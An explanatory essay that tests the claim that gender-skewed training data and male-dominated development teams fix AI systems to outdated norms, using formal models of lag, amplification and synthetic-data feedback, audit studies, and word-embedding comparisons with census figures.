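# How Gender Bias in Training Data and Development Teams Can Fix Automated Systems to Outdated Social Norms

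## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An automated system shows gender bias when it treats or portrays women and men differently, whether it writes text, generates pictures, ranks job applicants, prices loans or suggests diagnoses. A common explanation in research papers and policy statements is that these systems learn from records of a less equal past and are built by mostly male teams, so old gender norms pass into present decisions. A stronger version of the claim adds that new systems increasingly learn from the output of earlier ones, which could keep the old norms in place after society has moved on.

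That explanation combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Testing them requires some understanding of how a program comes to represent women and men.

### How a model learns from examples

A large language model (LLM) can learn to associate nurses with women from its training text, without anyone programming that rule. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge amount of text. If the text contains "The nurse said that" followed by "she", the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make "she" more probable after similar fragments.

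The size of the shift depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose "she" follows in 80 of every 100 such sentences and "he" in the other 20. If the model gives "she" a probability of p, its average penalty is $-0.8\log p-0.2\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at p = 0.8. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by reproducing the proportions in its training data, meaning the text, images or past decisions from which it learns. The penalty is calculated the same way whether a sentence dates from 1975 or 2025, and whether it reflects a fact about nurses or a habit of writing about them.

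A program that screens job applicants learns in much the same way, but it predicts past decisions. If recruiters used to turn down qualified women, predicting rejection for similar women lowers the program's penalty during training.

Developers then change the pretrained model's behaviour in post-training. They give it model answers to imitate, ask people to rate competing answers, and adjust it towards the kind the raters prefer. This stage may be able to reverse what the model learned in pretraining. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had models write story openings about people in 106 occupations. GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy post-training, made 82% of its main characters men. In ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of main characters. GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size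 and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training caused the reversal. It does show that models don't always reproduce the skew in their training text.

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model rather than recorded from people. Developers make some of it on purpose. They also collect some unintentionally when they gather text from the web, because people publish generated text there.

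### The claim in five links

With those terms in hand, the claim looks like this:

1. The record leans towards the past. The text, pictures and decisions that developers can collect come from earlier years, and many come from years when women held fewer jobs of high rank.
2. The model learns that lean.
3. The developers fail to notice it, or notice and fail to correct it. The make-up of the teams matters here.
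4. The output affects decisions about people, or the beliefs of people who see it.
5. The output enters the next training set, and the process starts again.

The weaker version of the claim needs only the first four. A hiring tool could turn women away for years even if none of its output ever returned to a training set. But systems can *fix* a norm in place only if something keeps renewing it. Their output could return to training data, or they could influence people enough to change what those people write and decide. The chain can also break in the middle. If developers find the skew and remove it, a lopsided archive doesn't distort the output, but if they overcorrect, they create a skew in the other direction.

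### Three baselines

Calling an output biased means that it departs from some baseline, and researchers use three. The first is equal treatment, under which gender should make no difference. Résumés that differ only in the applicant's gender should get the same score, and an engineer in a story should be as likely to be a woman as a man if the gender isn't specified. The second is current statistics, under which the output should match the share of women in the job today. The third is surveyed beliefs, under which the output should match what people say when asked who does the job.

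The same output can be judged very differently depending on the standard used. For example, the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) calculated from official figures that women made up 78.8% of full-time human resources workers in the United States in 2025. If a model wrote 100 stories about a human resources worker and made the worker a woman in 79 of them, it would match current statistics but be 29 percentage points above an equal split. Anyone who thinks stories shape career choices would call this a stereotype. If a survey found that people picture the job as 65% female (an invented figure), the model would also be exaggerating the public's belief.

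The appropriate baseline depends on the task. A writing assistant for novelists could defensibly match the gender makeup of the workforce. But a screening program that preferred female applicants for human resources jobs because most people in those jobs are women would be discriminating, even if its data on the workforce were accurate.

The baselines of public belief and official statistics also agree more closely in some countries than in others. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often performs each of 22 occupations and household tasks. Across the 12 occupations, the correlation between people's answers and official statistics was 0.95 in the United States, where only 30 people took part, and 0.42 in India. The Indian correlation rose to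 0.89 for five formal-sector jobs such as doctor and teacher. Most of the disagreement was in informal work, where official surveys undercount women, so a mismatch between belief and statistics is sometimes due to errors in the statistics.

The same set of stories can be cited as evidence that models favour women and as evidence that they stereotype. Chen and colleagues compared model-written stories with US labour figures and with ratings of how male or female people consider each occupation. The ten newer models wrote a larger share of women than either the labour figures or the ratings implied. But each model's ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched the ratings more closely than the labour figures. The difference was small for GPT-4o (a rank correlation of 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour figures) and larger for the small model Gemma 2 2B (0.74 and 0.66).

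Measurement can't show which baseline is the right target. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model that matches local beliefs repeats patterns the local population may be trying to change, while a model that aims for balance imposes its developers' values. They leave the choice to policymakers, the organisations that deploy the models and the communities affected.

### What "outdated" adds

An output can be biased without being outdated. An outdated output differs from the present in the direction of the past, and showing this requires three numbers: the relevant share in the past, in the present and in the output.

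According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012), 34% of physicians and surgeons in the United States were women in 2011. Suppose the share today is 44%. If women make up 34% of the doctors a model generates, its output is ten points behind and therefore outdated. A model that generates 70% women is much further from the current share, but its output is not outdated. A model that generates 15% women may have been trained on text from well before 2011, or it may show bias amplification, in which a system's output is more skewed than its training data. The output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

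Many studies lack one of the three numbers. Chen and colleagues used stereotype ratings from 2003 and labour figures from 2023, so a closer match to the ratings could mean that the models reproduce either an old picture of work or a popular one that is still current. The UC Davis essay *Future Faces of Research* states outright that models' assumptions are outdated, because texts from twenty years ago, when far fewer women held senior posts, now shape them. In its example, ChatGPT was asked what the mayor's son should call the mayor and answered "Dad". That could be an outdated assumption, but if most mayors are still men, it could equally be a guess from current statistics.

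A system can also lag behind society without being stuck. Suppose that women's share of an occupation rises by one percentage point a year, and that developers train a new model every year on text spread evenly over the previous twenty. The share each model reflects will be about ten points too low, but it will rise as fast as the real share. If the real share settles at 50%, the models will reach 50% within twenty years.

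Lock-in means that models stop catching up with society, or that they slow social change itself. The first could happen if the models' own earlier output filled more and more of the training text, so that each new model changed less than the one before. The second could happen if people adopted the models' picture of the occupation and fewer women entered it as a result. In that case, the gap between model and society would shrink because society had stopped changing, and an audit comparing the two would misleadingly show an improvement.

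In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in strictly, as a set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their formal model, the entrenchment is irreversible. They describe a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people during pretraining and post-training, influence their users' beliefs, and then learn those influenced beliefs. They also name forces that work against this loop, such as human fact-checking, and leave open which effect is stronger. Their simulations do not cover gender norms, so the paper offers a definition and a mechanism for this subject but no direct evidence.

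### The claim in its authors' terms

Susan Leavy of University College Dublin made an early version of the claim in *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, 2018), where she wrote that the over-representation of men among designers "could quietly undo decades of advances in gender equality". Part of her argument concerns language. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, "Mr" occurs more often than "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms" combined. Writers have increasingly stopped using "he" and "mankind" to mean everybody, but a model trained on older text may bring that usage back. Leavy also observed that most of the leading researchers on bias in AI were women, and inferred that people whom bias can hurt are more likely to see it and try to fix it.

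That observation shows who took up the problem. Her conclusion depends on a mixed team building a less biased product, and the observation is weak evidence for that. The United Nations Development Programme's *AI, gender bias and development* argues more modestly that men do not set out to make systems less representative and women do not automatically make them fairer, but that somebody in a more diverse industry is more likely to notice a bias and question it.

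Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Their version of the claim concerns the passage of time and offers no theory about developers' gender. They argued that social movements change norms partly by changing language, while a training set stays as it was on the day it was collected. Training is so expensive that even large corporations probably could not retrain often enough to keep up. Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered new shootings of Black people faster, and also went back to write and update articles about earlier ones. A model trained before then would lack the new events and have an older account of the earlier ones. On gender, they pointed to #MeToo, which changed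 what many people regard as acceptable sexual behaviour from men in power.

Despite its name, the value-lock described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly a lag, since newer training data would fix it. The argument that retraining costs too much is also weaker now, because Qiu and colleagues could study a series of GPT versions trained on new human data. A less famous part of the argument, that movements the media ignore leave little text behind, holds up better because retraining can't recover what nobody wrote down.

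The bluntest version of the claim comes from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, whose June 2026 statement *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* calls sexist responses "the predictable output of AI systems trained on decades of unequal representation". Jayathma Wickramanayake, the agency's lead on digital technologies, told Carmo (2026), in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, that the bias results from choices people keep making "in training data, in design rooms, in policy documents". The agency added that women make up only 30% of the AI workforce and that 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy.

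The claim's headline numbers are old and do not describe the models of 2026. UN Women reported that about 20% of LLM responses to prompts beginning with a person's gender were sexist or misogynistic. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* traces the figure to UNESCO, whose 2024 study found that rate in one model, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Another figure, that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias, had already appeared in an explainer that UN Women published in June 2024.

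The most complete version of the claim is in the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (October 2026). It names four mechanisms: AI systems learn from an unequal past; they encode stereotypes and generate gendered output; they make bias harder to detect by presenting that output as objective; and they amplify bias when their output becomes training data for the next model. The list does not include developers' gender. The institute blames unexamined defaults and tests too narrow to reveal the harm, mistakes that both men and women could make. The report also covers bias that need not come from outdated norms, such as its finding that two risk-assessment tools in criminal justice overstated women's risk of rearrest. This is a gender bias, but a tool built mainly on data about men could make the same error in a society with no outdated ideas about women.

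### Which evidence bears on which link

Researchers can test whether text and images lean towards the past by comparing them with official statistics, ideally from several different years. To test whether models learn this bias, researchers can run training experiments that change the data and hold everything else constant. Formal models help with studying both learning and feedback, but they can only show what would follow if their assumptions held.

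To test whether developers' gender makes a difference, researchers need to compare what different developers or teams notice and build, not just count the women in the workforce.

Auditors have two main ways to test the output itself. In a prompt audit, they send a model many similar requests and count patterns in its output, such as the share of women among its fictional doctors. In a paired audit, they submit two records that differ only in gender, such as two résumés, and compare the decisions. Neither method reveals why a skew exists, because post-training can change how a model's training data affects its output, and neither shows that the output affected anyone. Evidence of effects on decisions comes from reports and legal rulings on systems in use. Evidence of effects on beliefs comes from exposure experiments, in which researchers show people a system's output and measure how their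 views or choices change.

The return of model output into training data is the hardest part to observe. Researchers can train models on their own output in a laboratory and measure how a gender skew changes, but the result applies to commercial models only if those models are trained on enough generated material and their developers do not filter or rebalance it. To show lock-in, researchers would also need to repeat the same measurement on successive generations of models and compare the results with figures for society over the same years, because they cannot tell from a single audit, however large, whether a system is stuck or lagging but still changing.

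## Formal models of how old patterns persist

A formal model reduces a society and its AI systems to a few quantities and rules, so that anyone can check what follows from them. Three processes are simple enough to model this way: choosing the most likely answer, learning from text accumulated over decades, and learning from the output of earlier systems. Figures in the worked examples are invented for illustration unless they are credited to a named study.

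### Picking the likeliest answer

Suppose that 60% of the engineers in the training text are men, and that a language model has learned this share exactly. For a story about an engineer, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a man and 0.4 to a woman. Separate software then uses these probabilities to choose the words. If the software chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 600 of 1,000 stories will have a male engineer. If it always chooses the most likely option, all 1,000 stories will have a male engineer.

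A setting called temperature, T, produces results between these two cases. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the share of men stays at 60%. At T = 0.5, the software squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, which gives 69% men after rescaling. At T = 0.25, the share rises to 84%. The training data and the model are the same in every case.

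Always picking the most likely option also hides gradual change. While women's share of engineers in the training text rises from 20% to 49%, the system's stories contain no female engineers. At 51%, every engineer is a woman. To an auditor, the system would appear outdated for decades and then far ahead of its time, even though its training data was current throughout.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this kind of amplification in programs that label photographs. The cook was a man in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained program labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new ones. A program scored only on correct answers scores better by guessing "woman" when the picture is unclear.

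Cooking showed more amplification than most activities. Across 212 activities the average was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples. The program amplified skews toward men as well as women. For example, men performed 88% of the "tuning" in the training pictures and all of it in the program's labels. Zhao and colleagues then forced the program's overall gender ratios to stay close to those in the training data. On test pictures, this removed about 40% of the amplification and lowered accuracy from 24.14% to 24.01%.

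That fix barely reduced accuracy, but other fixes can reduce it more. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues worked out how the most accurate possible program would sort items into two groups using imperfect evidence. Suppose the larger group has 75% of the items and the two groups' averages on the evidence are half a standard deviation apart. The most accurate program then puts almost every item in the larger group, and any correction makes it less accurate. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the program puts about 79% of items in the larger group by their formula, close to the true share. Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind of amplification, in which a program with too few training examples relies too much on weak clues. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) likewise found that amplification varied with a model's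 capacity and the amount of training data, so no standard rate applies to every system.

In language models, post-training can have the same effect as always picking the most likely answer. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tried to make small models match official statistics, under which 21% of US software developers are women. Without extra training, women made up 8% of the software developers in the output. After direct preference optimization, a common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, they made up none. About 79 of every 100 pairs for this job marked the man as the better answer, and the method pushed the model towards the gender preferred in most pairs instead of a 79–21 split. When the target was an even split, all four models still ended up with a single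 gender for each occupation.

The software that picks the words can add its own skew. Ordinary chatbots write one word after another, and at temperature T = 1 their output follows the model's probabilities exactly. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and can fill them in anywhere in the text. The default software for one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability. It is therefore less likely to keep a "she" with a probability of 40% than a "he" with 60%. The researchers estimate that this rule alone would cut the chance of referring to a woman from 40% to 22%.

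In their most striking example, LLaDA's own probabilities made a story's manager a woman 66% of the time, but the default software produced a woman in only 21% of stories. Favouring the likelier gender doesn't explain this gap, because it would have added women. Che and colleagues found that the software also fills in the most certain words first, and that in LLaDA those words tend to make a man more probable by the time the software reaches the first pronoun. In stories where the model started out roughly neutral, the share of men was 55% when the software filled in one word or word fragment at a time and 80% when it filled in four. Choosing the pronoun first removed the problem and took very little extra computing.

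Amplification favours whichever gender a model is already more likely to choose, and in recent models that is often women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that a model produced female characters more often than US workforce figures would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and that each stage of post-training widened the gap. Raising the temperature made the model less likely to produce a woman, as expected mathematically when women are the likelier choice. But most mentions of these occupations in the post-training text the study examined were associated with men. Picking the likeliest answer can exaggerate an existing tendency to choose women, but it can't explain how that tendency arose in a model trained on such text.

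### Text that piles up

Suppose that women's share of a job rises by one percentage point a year, from 20% to 50% over 30 years, and that text written about the job each year reflects that year's share. A developer then trains a model on all 30 years of text. If each year contributes the same amount of text, the average share in the text is 35%. The model is then 15 percentage points behind the current share, or 15 years at this pace.

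People publish more text every year, though. If the yearly volume doubles every five years, slightly more than half of the archive comes from the last five years, and the average share is about 43%.

Both results follow from the rule that the lag equals the speed of social change multiplied by the average age of the text. In a 30-year archive with equal yearly volumes, the average age is 15 years. If the volume instead grows at a rate r, the average age in a very long archive is 1/r. Doubling every five years means $r=\ln 2/5\approx 0.139$, so 1/r is about 7.2 years, and limiting the archive to 30 years lowers the average age to 6.7. For a given archive, the lag is largest in the jobs that have changed fastest. In a job where women's share rises by only a fifth of a point a year, the same growing 30-year archive would put the model 1.3 points behind.

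Once society stops changing, the lag also shrinks faster if the archive is growing faster. If the share stays at 50% from year 30, the archive would still be 7.5 points behind after another 30 years with equal yearly volumes, but less than 2 points behind after ten years with doubling.

These figures hold only if developers know how old their text is. *Dated Data* (2024) examined snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train most language models. The snapshots often held several versions of the same document, and much of their text was far older than the snapshot's date. Software for removing duplicates often missed the extra versions. If the text in the example were on average five years older than its labeled date, the lag would grow from about 7 points to about 12.

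The mix of years in the training data affects the text a model is trained on. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared three large pretraining collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025, and found that vocabulary, topics and meaning shifted over time. Some of that shift came from changes in which sites the crawler visited, so a trend in the text may not reflect a trend in society. The study did not measure gender shares.

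A reasonable objection to this averaging is that a model can learn different likely continuations for "In 1995, the surgeon said that" and "In 2025, the surgeon said that." If it learns the difference well, a prompt with a recent date could get a current answer even from a mostly old archive. The arithmetic applies best to requests that give no hint of a date, such as a request for a story about a surgeon.

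### Recycled output

An archive of human text becomes more current as people add new writing. Model-generated text could slow this process, because it brings the social patterns an earlier model learned into the next training set.

Let $m(t)$ be the share of women in the output of model generation t, $h(t)$ the share in what people write at that time, and s the fraction of training data that is synthetic. If the next generation learns the mixture exactly, then

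$$m(t+1)=s\,m(t)+(1-s)\,h(t).$$

Suppose that the human share rises by g in each generation, and write $d(t)=h(t)-m(t)$ for the gap. Subtracting the equation from $h(t+1)=h(t)+g$ gives

$$d(t+1)=g+s\,d(t).$$

In each generation, social change adds g to the gap, and the synthetic text carries over a fraction s of the old gap. The gap stops growing when $d=g+s\,d$, so the steady lag is

$$d=\frac{g}{1-s}.$$

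With no synthetic data (s = 0), the gap is g, because each model learns from text that people wrote one generation earlier. The gap is 2g at s = 0.5 and 10g at s = 0.9. Once it has settled, the models' share rises by g per generation, as fast as society's. If society stops changing, the gap is multiplied by s each generation and shrinks toward zero. The models freeze only at s = 1, when nobody adds human text.

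That version of the equations assumes that people ignore the models. Suppose instead that people move towards the models' picture by a fraction k of the gap in each generation:

$$h(t+1)=h(t)+g-k\,d(t).$$

The gap now follows $d(t+1)=g+(s-k)\,d(t)$ and settles at $g/(1-s+k)$. Society loses k times this amount from its trend in every generation, which leaves

$$g-\frac{k\,g}{1-s+k}=\frac{g}{1+k/(1-s)}.$$

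With a trend of one point per generation, the results are:

| Synthetic fraction s | Lag if people ignore the models (k = 0) | Trend in society if k = 0.05 | Trend in society if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 0.95 points | 0.83 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 0.91 points | 0.71 points |
| 0.9 | 10 points | 0.67 points | 0.33 points |
| 0.99 | 100 points | 0.17 points | 0.05 points |

(The 100-point lag is only the value towards which the gap heads. Women's share would reach its ceiling long before that.)

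For any fixed k, the trend approaches zero only as s approaches 1. Even if people closed the whole gap in every generation (k = 1), training text that was half human-written would keep the trend at a third of its original speed. At s = 1 the models never change, and society stops changing when it is g/k above them, which is 20 points if g is one point and k is 0.05.

The slowdown can still be serious. At s = 0.9 and k = 0.05, a rise that would have taken 30 generations takes about 45. The slowdown also narrows the gap an audit would find. At the same s, raising k from 0 to 0.2 reduces that gap from 10 points to 3.3.

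The result depends heavily on g. The equations assume that whatever drives the change, such as schooling, law or the example of women already in the job, stays equally strong however long the models lag. If it weakened too, progress could stop well before s reached 1.

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) proved a similar result under more general conditions. Models that retrain on an accumulating mix of human and synthetic data still converge to the true distribution if every round adds new human data and any bias in that data fades. The upper bound on their error after t rounds shrinks roughly as $t^{-a}$, where a is the smallest of three numbers: the fraction of new data that is human, the rate at which the model would learn from clean data, and the rate at which the bias fades. If the human fraction is the smallest, at 10%, halving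 the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If the bias never fades, the models converge to the biased distribution, as they would without synthetic data.

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises experiments in which models avoided collapse when developers added generated data to the old human data instead of replacing it.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same pair of update rules but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, people learn from each other and from an AI system that blends its own past output with their current opinions. When the system updates quickly, almost no way of weighting groups in its training improves people's knowledge across a wide range of societies, though some weightings do when it updates slowly enough. Fast updating feeds people's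 opinions back to them just after the system has shaped those opinions.

The difference comes from what people are trying to learn. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people try to learn a fixed fact and each receives one piece of evidence at the start, so old information never goes out of date. But women's share of a job changes over time, so any weight on past output makes estimates lag further behind the current share. If a developer retrains slowly to avoid echoing past output, the system will describe an older society.

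### Evidence counted twice

None of the equations so far produces lock-in while people keep supplying a fixed share of new text. In Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in occurs much earlier because new evidence loses its influence.

The model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, noisy measurement and reports an overall estimate and its certainty to the system. The system combines the reports and sends the result back. People treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier reports. Someone who told the system "about 30%" last week hears "about 30%" this week and becomes more confident. Their next report includes that extra confidence, which the system passes on to everyone else.

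Two numbers set the strength of the loop. The system gives people's reports a weight of $\lambda_1$, and people give the system's reports a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means taking the stated certainty at face value. The result changes abruptly at

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2=1.$$

Below this threshold, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while real measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so chance events in the first few rounds outweigh everything people measure later, and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations on each side of the threshold. With the left-hand side at 0.9, the estimates converged towards the truth. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

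With 100 people, a weight just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each member of a large group less, so the left-hand side needn't grow with N. A chatbot with millions of users therefore doesn't necessarily produce lock-in. The result also requires that nobody ever realizes the system is repeating their own views. The model treats the unknown number as fixed. If it were women's share of the workers in an occupation, and that share kept rising, a locked-in estimate would fall further behind every year.

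The models differ in how much weight they give new human text. In the recycling equations the weight is always 1 − s, while in the model of mutual trust it falls towards zero as confidence builds. Which is closer to reality depends on how developers weight new data and how readily people revise a view that a chatbot has confirmed many times, which can't be determined from either set of equations.

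Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that read and summarised all their opinions. The simulated people consulted the authority and revised their views for 200 rounds. On all four topics, which included population decline and a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign finance, opinions clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they started in two opposed camps and ended at around 0.9.

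This shows that the loop can work through written opinions as well as numbers. It is weak evidence about real people, because the instructions specified how much each simulated person should trust the authority, and no new facts arrived that might have changed anyone's mind. One model also played every part, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured diversity by how little two randomly chosen concepts tended to have in common. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

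The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, though for one switch the result weakened or reversed under other measures. When Qiu and colleagues followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

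The timing fits a feedback loop, since the newer versions had learned from more recent human data. It also fits more ordinary explanations, such as users bringing a new version more of the tasks it does better and fewer of others. The messages record what people typed, which isn't the same as what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The evidence also doesn't cover gender norms, and a population could discuss a narrower range of moral topics while its views on women's work kept changing.

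### One audit figure, several explanations

In these equations, a system can slow social change or speed it up. It slows change only if its output contains fewer women than society does. Chen and colleagues found more women in stories written by ten newer models than in US labour figures. If output like that influenced people, the gap d would be negative, and the same value of k that slows the trend in the table would speed it up.

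Developers can also reverse the lag. If post-training adds c points to women's share in every generation, the steady lag when people ignore the models becomes $(g-c)/(1-s)$. At s = 0.9, a correction of one point per generation removes a ten-point lag, and a correction of two points puts the models ten points ahead, because recycling multiplies the developers' correction as well as the old pattern. The make-up of development teams could matter through its effect on c, but nothing in the algebra suggests that a mixed team would choose a larger or better c than a team of men.

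Both s and k are hard to estimate. Estimating k would take experiments on people that measure effects lasting for years, since a shift in opinion right after reading a story might fade by the next day. The synthetic fraction is hard even to define. Wang and colleagues note that people now draft and edit a lot of text with AI systems, so it is neither human nor synthetic. They also list steps that their theory leaves out, including people's choices about which output to publish and developers' filtering and post-training. Any of these could widen or close the gap.

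Several processes can produce the same gap, so even a perfect audit of a model's output wouldn't identify the cause. Suppose that women hold 50% of the posts in an occupation, after a rise of one point a year, but make up 40% of the characters in a model's stories. Training on human text spread evenly over the previous twenty years would produce that result. So would yearly generations of models trained on 90% synthetic data. An archive that doubles every five years would imply 43%, and a temperature of about 0.7 would lower that to 40%. Newer text would help if the archive is old, and filtering out generated text would help if the cause is synthetic data, but neither would undo the effect of a low temperature. An auditor would need the dates of the training text, its synthetic fraction and the software's settings to tell these cases apart.

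## Comparing online text and images with official statistics

Calculations of how text accumulates over time rely on the assumption that what people write about a job in a given year reflects who does the job that year. Researchers can test this by measuring how strongly text associates each occupation with women or men and comparing the results with official statistics.

### How a program turns words into positions

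Counting phrases in text can give a misleading picture of who does a job. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers mention a worker's gender when it is unusual, so a simple count would make nursing look like a man's job.

A word embedding avoids some of this problem by using the whole context around a word. Training software gives every word a position, represented by a list of numbers, and adjusts the positions as it processes the text until words that appear in similar contexts are close together. "Nurse" ends up near "hospital", and if the sentences around it resemble sentences about women, it also ends up closer to "she" than to "he".

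Word embeddings often use 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show how researchers measure a word's association with gender. Suppose "she" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is at (−0.8, 0.6). They differ only in the first number, so that number measures gender. If "nurse" is at (0.3, 0.95) and "engineer" is at (−0.2, 0.98), "nurse" leans towards women by 0.3 and "engineer" towards men by 0.2. With 300 numbers, "he" and "she" usually differ in many of them, so researchers calculate how far along the line from "he" to "she" each word lies.

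Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how strongly occupations were associated with "she" or "he" in a public word embedding trained on Google News articles. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were among the occupations furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and philosopher were among those furthest towards "he". The researchers then generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten people in the United States to judge each pair. Twenty-nine of the pairs, including "sewing" and "carpentry", were each called stereotypes by at least half of the judges. Gender also affected the distances between words that don't mention it. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both receptionists and softball are associated with women in text.

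Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words, replacing reaction times with distances between words in an embedding of web text. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, as in the tests on people. The embedding covered 840 billion words, according to Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. The article also reported that Google Translate at the time turned two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

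Caliskan and colleagues could also predict the percentage of women in 50 US occupations from the positions of the words. Narayanan wrote in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that some of the associations are prejudices and others are facts about the world, and that algorithms have no good way to tell them apart.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that the test used by Caliskan and colleagues systematically overestimates bias. It also proved that subtracting the gender component from a word's position, as Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, is equivalent under certain conditions to training on unbiased text.

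### A century of text and the census

A word embedding trained on text from a single decade reflects that decade's associations. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared nine such embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on Google Books and a historical collection of American English. For more recent language, Garg and colleagues used the Google News embedding.

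They averaged the positions of words for women, such as "she" and "female", to get a single position f, and did the same for men to get m. For an occupation at position w, they compared the two distances, which amounts to

$$\text{score}=\lVert w-m\rVert-\lVert w-f\rVert.$$

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women. Garg and colleagues then compared the scores with women's share of each occupation in US census data.

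In the Google News embedding, women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499). The relationship was weaker in the historical text. It was statistically significant in every decade, but in the weakest decade the census figures accounted for only 12% of the variation. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a similar pattern for the United Kingdom, with a correlation of 0.57 between word associations and official employment figures for 62 occupations.

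The relationship between scores and census shares also stayed fairly stable over time. One line fitted to all nine decades predicted the scores almost as well as a model with a separate adjustment for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women whether the text came from the 1920s or the 1980s. Averaged over all occupations, the scores moved steadily towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of those occupations rose.

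That result means the date of the training text matters. A program trained on books from the 1950s would learn to associate work with men more strongly than one trained on books from the 1990s, even with the same software and amount of text. The oldest of these decades matter much less for a model trained mostly on web pages, unless its developers add digitised books.

It's harder to tell whether writers have an outdated picture of the occupations they describe. In every decade's historical text, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the words for men. Authors who picture a profession as it was in their youth would produce this tilt while women are entering it, but so would the old habit of using "he" for people in general. The census comparison can't separate these explanations, because it pairs each decade's text with the same decade's workforce. Many occupations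 keep a similar place in the ranking from most male to most female for a long time, so even text that was twenty years out of date could correlate well with current figures.

Descriptions of women changed along with their work, though at different speeds. Garg and colleagues scored 230 adjectives, and the scores modestly matched surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how male or female each adjective seemed. The largest change between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" became more associated with women.

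Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960. At that rate, they would have reached parity a little after 2020, but this estimate extends a small trend thirty years beyond the data. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. If these patterns continued, newer text would weaken some stereotypes in a model's training data and leave others largely unchanged.

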